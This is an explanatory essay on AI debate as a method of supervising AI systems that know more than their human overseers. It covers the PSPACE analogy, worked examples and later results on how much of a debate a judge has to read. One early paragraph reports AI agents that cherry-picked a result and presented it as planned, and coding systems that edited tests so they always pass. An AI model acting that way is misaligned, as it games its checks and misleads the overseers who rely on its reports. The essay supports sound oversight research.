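# Can most important questions be settled by a short debate? The PSPACE analogy behind AI debate

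## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If honesty is the best way to win, the judge ends up with the right answer even when they could not have worked it out alone.

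The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Alongside the debate game, they offered an analogy with computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Read loosely, the analogy suggests that one short exchange can settle a question whose full justification is far too large for anyone to read. The analogy does not establish that most questions worth asking are of this kind, a further claim that is easy to infer from it but needs its own argument.

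### The supervision problem

Much of AI training depends on somebody being able to tell good work from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate what to do. For others, such as Irving and colleagues' example of a robot doing a backflip, a person cannot do the task but can recognize success. In harder tasks, an answer can look fine but have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but it may claim flaws that aren't there, and the person may not be able to tell.

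Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the more current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups, then write up the most surprising one as if it had planned that analysis from the start. Nobody thought to forbid this in the instructions, and even an expert would find it hard to judge the full output directly. They add that AI systems trained on software tasks have edited the tests so that they always pass, and that some of these systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

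Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have to supervise systems that produce vast quantities of material with a comparatively small amount of human feedback. The supervision also has to be good enough for the model, and Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that building training procedures strong enough to supervise a model gets harder as the model gets stronger.

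Irving described how he arrived at debate in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Christiano had already proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person assembles the results. Irving was thinking about training one module to answer questions, another to explain the answers, and another to explain the explanations, which seemed like adding one complication after another. Then AlphaGo mastered the board game Go by searching through possible moves and playing against itself. If each module's job is to find flaws in the previous module's output, the series of modules becomes a two-player game, and machine learning had just proved very good at such games.

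### The game, and a vacation

In its simplest form the debate game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They alternate short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge looks at the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The judge's instructions can be as plain as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". Neither debater is assigned to lie, and a debater who thinks the opponent's answer is correct can give the same answer. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the opening answer, on the theory that a debater who expects a strong opponent will open with something it can defend.

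Irving and colleagues use the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. If the judge could reliably compare any two destinations, the debate could stop there and still produce the best possible answer, because Alice would have to name the best destination to avoid losing to a better suggestion. But the judge's comparison is not reliable. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, then switches to Alaska when Alice says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

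This sequence is a line of argument. Each statement answers the one before it and can flip the judge's opinion, so the debate shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain. After Bob's first move, the judge may have forgotten about passports and thought the question was settled. The debate ends when one side decides that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice answers "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii!", she has conceded that Bali beat Alaska, and she loses, even if Hawaii is the better choice. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be odd between people who are trying to learn from each other, but they are describing debaters at the end of training, who should have opened with Hawaii.

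Most possible arguments about the vacation never come up in the debate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) retells the story with more of the argument tree, meaning all the claims, objections and replies that bear on the question. On another branch, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Other branches deal with jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. Bali wins in this version. Irving and Askell reason that if Alice is a good debater, she chose the passport objection because she expected it to do best, so its failure gives the judge some evidence that the heat and jet lag objections would have failed too.

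That inference depends heavily on what Alice knows. If the passport office had suspended its expedited service and she did not know, she would resign, and the judge would book a trip to Bali. Irving and Askell accept that answers get worse when debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, but they hope that evenly matched debaters will at least not produce a malicious result.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

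In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They note that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they also hope that debaters playing their best will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods will find this way of playing, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

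The central claim is about who wins a debate and doesn't cover how long the debate takes. The paper argues separately that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many considerations, each with its own supporting points. A debate follows only one branch at each fork, so it can be short even when the whole tree of arguments is enormous. This works only if refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. Competitive human debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered, but here a debater who catches a single false statement should win, however good the other statements sounded. According to the paper, some judges will probably find this unintuitive.

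Some arguments seem instead to be long chains, in which every step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues answer that a chain can be turned into a tree. The debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. After ten choices, a chain of 1,024 steps shrinks to a single step. This works when the debater can write down the halfway point and the judge can follow it, which is easy to arrange for a calculation but much harder for, say, a historian's sense of a period. The word "usually" in the paper's argument is broad, and the paper offers no survey of real arguments to support it.

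### P, NP and PSPACE

The formal argument for debate uses three classes of problems. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* defines all three for lay readers.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Finding the shortest route between two addresses on a map is in P, and navigation software does it quickly even on large maps.

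NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time if someone supplies a proof. For example, a salesman might ask whether he can visit every US state capital while driving less than 11,000 miles. Finding such a tour may take a very long search, but checking a proposed one takes only a few minutes of addition.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. Showing the judge one good opening move doesn't prove this, because a winning plan needs a reply to whatever the opponent does at every turn. A computer can settle the question with little memory by playing out one possible game at a time, noting the result and reusing the same memory for the next, though this would take an astronomical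 amount of time.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists expect the three classes to be different, though whether P equals NP is still an open problem. Irving and colleagues match each class to a way of supervising an AI system. A person who answers questions directly corresponds to P, and a person who checks answers that a system proposes corresponds to NP. A person who judges a debate corresponds to PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly.

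### Three claims that are easy to run together

The phrase "short debates can settle most questions" packs together three different claims:

- (a) Debate can in principle decide a very large class of questions.
- (b) The debates that do so are short.
- (c) Most of the questions people need answered belong to that class.

The 2018 paper proves a version of (a). It shows that debaters who play perfectly before a suitable polynomial-time judge can solve any problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper calls its complexity results "analogies only" and says that practical machine learning is unlikely to reach all of PSPACE.

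For (b), the paper proves something weaker and relies on the informal point about branching for the rest. The theorem guarantees a polynomial number of statements, which is short compared with an exponentially large tree but may still be far more than a person would sit through. For human judges, Irving and colleagues treat shortness as a condition that debate has to meet. The number of statements must be reasonably low, and by the end new statements should have stopped changing the judge's mind. Experimenters can test this by asking judges for their opinion during the debate. Even the theoretical work treated (a) and (b) separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observed in 2026 that earlier work had established which problems debate can solve but had not analysed how much of the debate a judge has to read.

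The paper does not state claim (c) as a result or a conjecture. The closest it comes is a hypothesis that the best play yields honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", which is about how far debate can go beyond the judge's own abilities, not what share of questions it covers. The paper says that debate is not expected to solve every problem, and that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. In the vacation example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

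Irving came closer to (c) in conversation. He told the Future of Life Institute that "there's not going to be magic in decision making", and that if a very smart person had a better way to answer some question, he would expect them to be able to explain the reasons, so that he would not have to take the answer on faith. He added that the person might find it very hard to explain how they had come up with those reasons, and that the reasons they gave might be rationalisations. So (c) began as a researcher's expectation about reasons in general, which did not cover whether the explanation would fit into a short debate. The broader hopes have also shrunk since Barnes and Christiano reported, in *Debate update* (2020), that they had found false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 has guarantees only for problems that break down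 into subclaims in a sufficiently error-tolerant way.

As it stands, (c) is also flawed, because complexity classes contain problems rather than individual questions. A problem, in this technical sense, is an infinite family of questions of growing length, like the Go question for every size of board. Where a particular person should spend a particular January is a single question, and a program could have the answer written into it. We therefore can't infer anything from the size of PSPACE about what fraction of people's questions debate could handle. For (c) to be true or false, it has to mention the judge.

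Rafael Harth did this with his Ideal Debate Factored Cognition Hypothesis. In his idealised game, the first debater gives an answer and a list of statements that support it, including the statement that the others together imply the answer. The second debater picks any statement on the list. The first debater then either supports that statement with a new list or stops, in which case the judge has to verify it. The first debater wins only if the judge becomes confident that the statement is true; thinking it 80 percent likely is not enough. The hypothesis is that for every question there is an argument tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf, meaning every statement where the argument stops.

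In symbols, let $d(s)$ be how hard it is for a given judge to verify statement $s$, on a scale where 1 is the hardest she can manage. The first debater chooses a tree $T$ for the correct answer, and the second chooses the path through it that ends in the hardest leaf. The hypothesis holds for a set of questions if, for each of them,

$$\min_{T}\ \max_{s\,\in\,\text{leaves}(T)} d(s) \le 1.$$

Harth proved that this is equivalent to a simpler condition. Suppose a set starts with every statement the judge can verify directly, and repeatedly grows to include whatever can be explained entirely in terms of statements already in it. Perfect debaters can handle exactly the questions whose answers are eventually in the set.

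"Every question" is stronger than (c), which needs only most of them, but the hypothesis has the right form because it ties the claim to a particular judge and a particular set of questions. It requires the tree to be finite but doesn't limit its depth, so it could hold even if (b) failed badly. It also covers only whether a debater with the truth can win. A liar might be able to win as well, and the 2018 paper's central claim is about that possibility.

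The vacation example shows how demanding the condition is. A judge can look up how long an expedited passport takes, but no fact the judge could look up would verify the statement "There are no larger considerations", which is one of the moves in Irving and Askell's tree. In the ordinary game, Bob can say this and challenge Alice to name a larger consideration, but in Harth's version the debater who says it has to break it down into things the judge can check.

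## Why can one line of argument stand in for a whole tree?

The vacation debate has a problem when it reaches a statement that the judge can't check. The formal version of debate rules this out. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with $H$, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It reads the question and everything the debaters have written, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice wants a 1 and Bob wants a 0. The model limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. We can then say exactly which yes-or-no questions a debate can answer, and how that changes as the debaters get more turns.

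### From no statements to many

With no statements, the judge alone answers a question $q$ by outputting $H(q)$. The problems that some judge of this kind can solve make up P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model learns from labels people supply. A large enough model can imitate any way of labelling, but it can't do better than its labels, except by smoothing out unsystematic mistakes.

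Alice now makes one statement, $x$, and the answer is yes if some $x$ gets the judge to output 1. In the salesman's problem, $x$ is the tour. This setup gives the class NP. It is analogous to reinforcement learning, where a model can find solutions no person would have found, as long as a person can recognize them as good.

If Bob gets a reply, $y$, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. The shortest version of the vacation debate has this form: there is a destination $x$ such that, for every rival $y$, the judge prefers $x$. With $n$ statements, the answer is yes when

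$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})=1,$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Each extra turn moves the debate one rung up a ladder of complexity classes:

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $H(q)=1$ | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$ | NP | reinforcement learning |
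| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | two-round games |
| a fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,\dots)=1$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | $n$-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with $n$ growing with the question | PSPACE | games of variable length |

A debate with seven turns stays at the seventh level of the polynomial hierarchy, however long the question is. Reaching PSPACE requires letting the number of turns grow with the length of the question.

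### Are there seven primes up to 16?

Six of the sixteen numbers are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all sixteen. So under the rules, Alice must say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he wants to dispute.

1. Alice says that there are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The first count is right and the second is one too high, so Bob picks 9 to 16.
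2. Alice says that there is 1 prime from 9 to 12 and that there are 2 from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
3. Alice says that there is 1 prime in 13 and 14 and 1 in 15 and 16. Bob picks 15 and 16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15.

The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't leave it out. Her two counts must add up to the number she is defending, so if that number is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob can pick it. If she had started with six, the correct total, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to attack.

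Alice must commit to both counts before Bob chooses. If she could wait, she would see him pick 9 to 16, give the true count of 2, and claim that the other five primes were in the half nobody would check.

Irving and colleagues describe this debate for all the primes of up to $n$ bits. The range holds $2^n$ numbers, but $n$ splits narrow the dispute to one of them. When $n$ is 100, the range holds about $10^{30}$ numbers, and the debate takes 100 splits and one primality test. The fastest method they cite for counting the primes directly, published in 1987, takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ in this case.

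### Halving a computation

The same method works for a long simulation, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells switch on or off at every step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Alice claims to know what a 30 by 30 board will look like after $2^{100}$ steps. A computer running a trillion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to reach that step.

To debate the claim, Alice writes down the board as it stands halfway through. Bob says which half contains the error, Alice writes down the board in the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge applies the rules once, to 900 cells, and sees who is right.

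The simulation's state must be small enough to write down, and each step must have only one correct result. The second condition excludes simulations with random noise, at least for this simple protocol.

We can use the halving method to prove that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. Suppose a computation uses $S$ bits of memory, including whatever it needs to keep track of its place in the program. It can then be in at most $2^S$ different states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so a computation that finishes must do so within $2^S$ steps. Alice claims that it finishes with the answer yes, and she and Bob halve the computation until one step is left, which takes about $S$ rounds.

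If Alice's claim is true, she can write down the true middle state each round and win. If it is false, at least one half contains an error whatever middle state she writes down, because two correct halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a half with an error each round and wins. For a problem in PSPACE, $S$ is polynomial in the length of the question, so the debate has polynomially many statements of polynomial length, and the judge can check the last step in polynomial time.

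Irving and colleagues give a two-sentence proof that relies on a textbook theorem, which states that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of alternating "there is" and "for every" choices. The usual proof of that theorem uses the same halving argument.

### Nothing beyond PSPACE

Conversely, a debate of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge can't solve anything outside PSPACE. A computer can work out who would win as it would for a capped game of Go, by going through the possibilities one at a time. It writes down one complete transcript and runs $H$ on it. Then it goes back to the last statement, replaces it with the next possible one, and runs $H$ again. When it has tried every possible last statement, it changes the one before, and so on back to the beginning. For each turn of the debate, it keeps one bit to record whether that turn's debater has found a winning statement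 yet.

If a debate has 100 statements of 100 bits each, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible transcripts, too many for any computer to check. But a search through them needs to store only one transcript at a time, which takes 10,000 bits, plus 100 bits for the record and whatever memory $H$ uses. Since PSPACE limits only memory, this search counts as a solution.

Together, the two directions give the equation that Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had already proved in *Alternation* (1981) that a machine able to switch between "there is" and "for every" choices solves in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves in polynomial memory. The 2018 paper's new idea was to let trained AI systems make the choices.

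### What a finished game is evidence of

A beginner at Go can't tell whether a strong player's opening move was good, but can watch the rest of the game, check that both sides followed the rules, and count the score at the end. AlphaZero is a system that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a debate in which the rules of Go are the judge. To debate whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves, the debaters play that game.

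One game can settle the question because of how perfect players move. Write $V(h)$ for the value of a debate or game after the moves $h$, with 1 meaning that Alice can force a win from there and 0 meaning that she can't. At the end, $V$ is whatever the judge outputs. Before that,

$$V(h)=\begin{cases}\max_x V(h,x) & \text{on Alice's turn}\\ \min_x V(h,x) & \text{on Bob's turn.}\end{cases}$$

If Alice is winning and plays perfectly, she stays winning whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob. So under optimal play the value never changes, and the judge can tell the value of the opening from the final position. Computing $V$ also involves all the branches that nobody played, but the judge doesn't need to see them.

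However, the record of the game is not a proof. Bob may have blundered on move 40, and a beginner reading the record couldn't tell. Irving and colleagues also note that an amateur can easily say who won a game but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes. The salesman's tour is different, because it's good no matter who found it or how badly they searched. The judge can learn about the rest of the tree from a debate transcript only if both debaters were good enough. In the Go comparison, an amateur who watches two professionals play once learns only which of them is probably stronger.

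### The link with amplification

Irving came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a method that corresponds to the same complexity class. To count the primes up to 16 by amplification, a person asks the system for the count from 1 to 8 and the count from 9 to 16, and adds the two. The system's answers rest on smaller questions of the same kind. The full tree has 31 questions on five levels. A debate about the same count examines one claim on each level.

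PSPACE can be defined through games of polynomial length or through recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure repeatedly calls itself on smaller parts of the problem. Debate uses the first and amplification the second, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

In practice, amplification and debate find the weak point of an answer differently. Basic amplification relies on a system that has learned to ask the subquestions a person would ask, while debate rewards an opponent for finding the weak point. If a person is choosing among 1,024 vacation destinations and can only compare two at a time, amplification needs something like a ten-round knockout tournament, but a debate needs only two moves. Debate can also work when no human could think of the subquestion that would expose a false answer. It loses these advantages if amplification's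 questioner is also trained as an opponent, and the two methods are then hard to tell apart.

Debate and amplification also place similar demands on people. Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Basic amplification similarly assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, with a human asking the questions. Irving and colleagues still call the equivalence far from exact. For example, a debate gets one verdict on the whole exchange, while amplification gets feedback on every step.

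### Is PSPACE really larger than P?

If P and PSPACE were the same class, a polynomial-time judge could solve every PSPACE problem alone, and debate would add nothing. As of December 2026, nobody has proved that the two classes differ. An article in Quanta Magazine (2025) describes their relationship as one of the central questions of complexity theory. So even in the idealized model, it is only a conjecture that debate improves on unaided judging. The notation in the 2018 paper is a little careless about this. It presents counting problems, such as the one about primes, as a strictly smaller class than PSPACE, which nobody has proved, since a proof would also show that P and PSPACE differ.

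The most direct recent progress came from Ryan Williams, who proved in 2025 that any computation of $t$ steps can be redone with only about $\sqrt{t}$ memory. It follows that some problems solvable with memory $s$ need close to $s^2$ steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require showing that a problem of this kind needs more steps than any fixed power of $s$. In the comments on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *Ryan Williams strikes again*, one reader called the result a huge step towards the separation, and complexity theorist William Gasarch asked whether any known barrier would stop the approach from proving it.

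AI systems then upended a good deal of complexity theory in the autumn of 2026 without settling this question. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for a formula with $n$ variables, where $c$ is some constant above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs

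$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, up to a polynomial factor, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$ but still grows faster than any polynomial. If the hypothesis had been true, P would have been different from NP, and so from PSPACE. Its failure closes off that argument but doesn't show that any of these classes are equal. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog he shares with Gasarch, adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, including the travelling salesman's.

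The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Fortnow called this the most important complexity result of the year so far, but doesn't think it provides a technique for separating the traditional classes. In June he had written on Computational Complexity (2026) that he did not expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime, and he repeated this on December 3 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). His forecast deserves some caution, as he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for itself within five years. It also concerns a harder problem than separating P from PSPACE, because a proof that P differs from NP would show that P differs from PSPACE, but somebody could prove the second without the first.

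Whether P equals PSPACE might not matter much in practice. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P could equal PSPACE in the same way, and a judge with limited time could then still benefit from a debate.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, but they infer from it that a weak judge doesn't have to limit the debaters. In principle, the only limits are how capable the models are and how well people can train them.

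The theorem assumes debaters far more capable than any real system. To defend the true number of primes up to $2^{100}$, Alice has to know the true count for every range that Bob might pick. To refute a false number, Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong, not just that one of them is. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead the judge. They admit that this hope is far from a solid argument.

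The theorem also lets us pick a suitable judge. For any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" for which debate works, but not every polynomial time judge will do. An algorithm that always votes for Alice runs in polynomial time too, and a debate in front of it decides nothing. For precisely stated problems, a single good judge is enough, because a computer can translate any PSPACE problem into one standard kind of logical formula, and the judge only has to evaluate formulas of that kind. Irving and colleagues conclude that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

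Finally, the judge must never make a mistake. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number except 15, which they think is prime. Alice can then claim seven primes, give counts that include 15, and win whatever Bob does. If she says six, Bob can lead her to 15 and win. Optimal play therefore produces the number of integers up to 16 that the judge would call prime, rather than the number that are prime. In the range up to $2^{100}$, Alice can search about $10^{30}$ numbers for such a mistake, and she only needs to find one.

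## How short is a short debate?

A debate of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. If a computation uses $S$ bits of memory, repeatedly halving the computation takes about $S$ rounds, and Alice writes down a state of $S$ bits in each round. The transcript, which includes everything the debaters write whether or not the judge reads it, therefore has about $S^2$ bits. For a computation with a million bits of memory (125 kilobytes), that is $10^{12}$ bits. A person reading this as ordinary text at 250 words a minute, without breaks, would need about 160 years.

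"Short" can refer to at least four quantities:

- the number of turns
- the length of the transcript
- the amount the judge reads
- the work the debaters do to play well.

One debate can be short by some of these measures and impractically long by others. For the claim about a 30 by 30 Game of Life board after $2^{100}$ steps, the halving debate takes 100 rounds, or 200 turns. The transcript has about 90,000 bits, nearly all of them in the boards that Alice writes down. The judge reads Bob's 100 choices to find the disputed step, then the boards before and after it, for a total of 1,900 bits. But the debaters have to know the true boards, which would take billions of years to compute.

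### Fewer turns, longer statements

Alice can use fewer rounds by writing more in each one. If she splits the $2^{100}$ steps into 1,024 pieces instead of two, she writes down 1,023 boards and Bob picks a piece. Ten rounds are then enough, but Alice writes 10,230 boards in total instead of 100. With only two rounds, she would have to write about $10^{15}$ boards in each.

A fixed number of turns is probably not enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. If statements have polynomial length, a debate with a fixed number of turns stays at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this result essentially to Larry Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall in 1976. Suppose that seven turns were enough for every problem in PSPACE. Any problem that a debate of eight turns, or 80, can decide is in PSPACE, so seven turns would be enough for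 that problem too. The hierarchy would then stop at its seventh level. Most complexity theorists expect that it never stops, though nobody has proved this. A rule such as "three speeches each" therefore probably gives up most of what the PSPACE theorem offers, even if the speeches are quite long.

### Counting what the judge reads

The judge doesn't have to read everything. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues consider questions too large to show to anyone, such as whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation. As they argue, the debaters could reveal small regions of the picture, or small parts of a long answer such as a 100-page report on quantitative easing. This works only if a debater can't fake what they reveal.

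In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the amount of reading into a formal measure, debate query complexity (DQC). Let $f$ be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer, 1 or 0, for every question $x$ of $n$ bits. One debater argues for 0 and writes the bits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. The other argues for 1 and writes $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$. They take turns, and both can see the question. The judge, $M$, may read any bit of the question or the transcript and use what it finds to decide where to look next. The debate works if the honest debater can always force the right verdict:

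$$f(x)=1:\quad \forall\alpha_1\,\exists\beta_1\cdots\forall\alpha_k\,\exists\beta_k\;\; M(x,\alpha,\beta)=1$$

$$f(x)=0:\quad \exists\alpha_1\,\forall\beta_1\cdots\exists\alpha_k\,\forall\beta_k\;\; M(x,\alpha,\beta)=0$$

$\mathrm{DQC}(f)$ is the smallest $\ell$ for which some judge who reads at most $\ell$ bits makes this work. The definition sets no limit on $k$, so the length of the transcript doesn't count toward $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, and neither does the debaters' work.

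### Pointing at one step

The paper's main tool is the single-step challenge, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose the question is whether the string 10110110 contains an odd number of 1s. It contains five, so the answer is yes. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. A circuit can compute the answer with seven gates that output 1 only when their two inputs differ. The first four take the string in pairs and output 1, 0, 1 and 1. The next two combine those values and output 1 and 0. The last combines these and outputs 1, for odd.

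To argue that the number is even, Alice needs the last gate to output 0. She has to write down a value for every gate. She might give the first four correctly, then write 1 for each of the next two, which would make the last gate output 0. Bob points to the sixth gate. The judge reads six bits: the three that name this gate, Alice's value for it, and its two inputs. The inputs are both 1, so the output should be 0, but Alice wrote 1, so Bob wins.

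As in the prime-counting debate, Alice could have moved the error but not avoided it.

Reading six bits instead of eight is no great saving. But for a string of a million bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one, and the judge reads only 23. In general, if a circuit with $s$ gates computes $f$, then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log_2 s+3.$$

Twenty-three bits hold about three letters of text. A judge can decide from so little because they already know the circuit, including the type of gate 700,000 and which two bits feed into it. DQC doesn't count this knowledge. For the odd-or-even question, the judge needs only a simple rule, but an irregular circuit might require a table as large as the circuit.

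Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol with a much shorter transcript. It adapts a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson devised to study circuit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Suppose that the circuit alternates between AND gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if either input is 1. Alice claims that the last gate, an AND gate, outputs 0. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, and she names it. That input comes from an OR gate. Bob says that this gate outputs 1, so he has to name an input that is 1. They work back through the circuit like this until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the whole transcript and one bit of the question, so

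$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \text{depth}+1.$$

For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, this method takes 1,001 reads and a transcript of 1,000 bits. The single-step challenge reduces the judge's reads to 23 by having Alice write a transcript of a million bits.

### Challenging the judge's own reasoning

The single-step challenge would also work for the Game of Life claim, but the transcript would be absurdly long. Alice would write out all $2^{100}$ boards, more than $10^{33}$ bits, and Bob would point to one wrong cell on one board. The judge would read 120 bits: 110 to find the cell, one for the cell itself, and nine for the cells on the previous board that determine it.

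Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by applying the challenge to the judge's reasoning instead of to the simulation. The debaters first hold the ordinary halving debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how a judge would evaluate that debate. The judge would follow Bob's choices to the last step, apply the rules of the game, and compare the result with Alice's board. A circuit of about a million gates is enough for this, so Bob needs 20 bits to point to an error and the judge reads 23 bits. The transcript grows from 90,000 bits to roughly a million.

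This method works for every problem in PSPACE. The judge of a PSPACE debate runs in polynomial time, so a circuit with at most $n^c$ gates can do the judging, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the problem. With the single-step challenge, the judge reads $c\log_2 n+3$ bits. Computer scientists write this as $O(\log n)$, meaning at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ once $n$ is large. The paper's main theorem is that such debates decide exactly one class of problems:

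$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

The "/poly" means that the computation also gets an advice string of polynomial length, which can depend on the question's length but not on its content.

To prove the other direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with any judge who reads at most $a\log_2 n$ bits. After each bit there are two possibilities for where to look next, so the judge could look in fewer than $n^a$ places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read. If a debater's later moves depend on what the opponent would have said in a skipped round, the debater imagines that the opponent said 0. A winning strategy still wins, because it works against every reply, including 0. The debate now has polynomial length, and the judge's rules for where to look fit into a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice string.

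The same reasoning limits the useful length of a transcript. A judge who reads 23 bits never needs a debate longer than $2^{23}$ rounds, or about 8 million.

### Twenty bits for a million-bit question

How little could a judge possibly read? If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, there must be some situation in which the judge looks at each bit. A judge who reads at most $\ell$ bits has fewer than $2^\ell$ places to look, so $2^\ell$ must be greater than $n$, which gives

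$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)>\log_2 n.$$

For a million bits, this means at least 20 reads. The odd-or-even question therefore needs between 20 and 23.

Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider pairs of questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, they construct a single transcript that could have come from an honest debater on either question, so the judge can tell the two apart only by reading the bit that differs. A judge that reads fewer than $\log_2 n-3$ bits will miss that bit for at least seven-eighths of the pairs, and will get one question in each of those pairs wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least 7/16, which exceeds the allowed maximum of 1/3.

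The paper's conclusion gives around 20 reads for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. This is too low, because 20 is the minimum and the number of reads the method needs depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that circuit has $n^3$ gates, the judge reads 63 bits. That is still very little, but Alice has to write $10^{18}$ bits, or 125 petabytes. The figure also doesn't apply to every function of a million bits, since a counting argument shows that most of them need far more reading.

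It would be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs much more than the minimum number of reads. If a problem needed at least $\log_2 n+6$ reads, the bound from the single-step challenge would imply that its circuits have at least $8n$ gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best lower bound anyone had proved for an explicit problem was about $5n$ gates. They think that either every efficiently computable function has very low DQC, or studying debates could lead to new results about circuits.

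### Judging by sound bites

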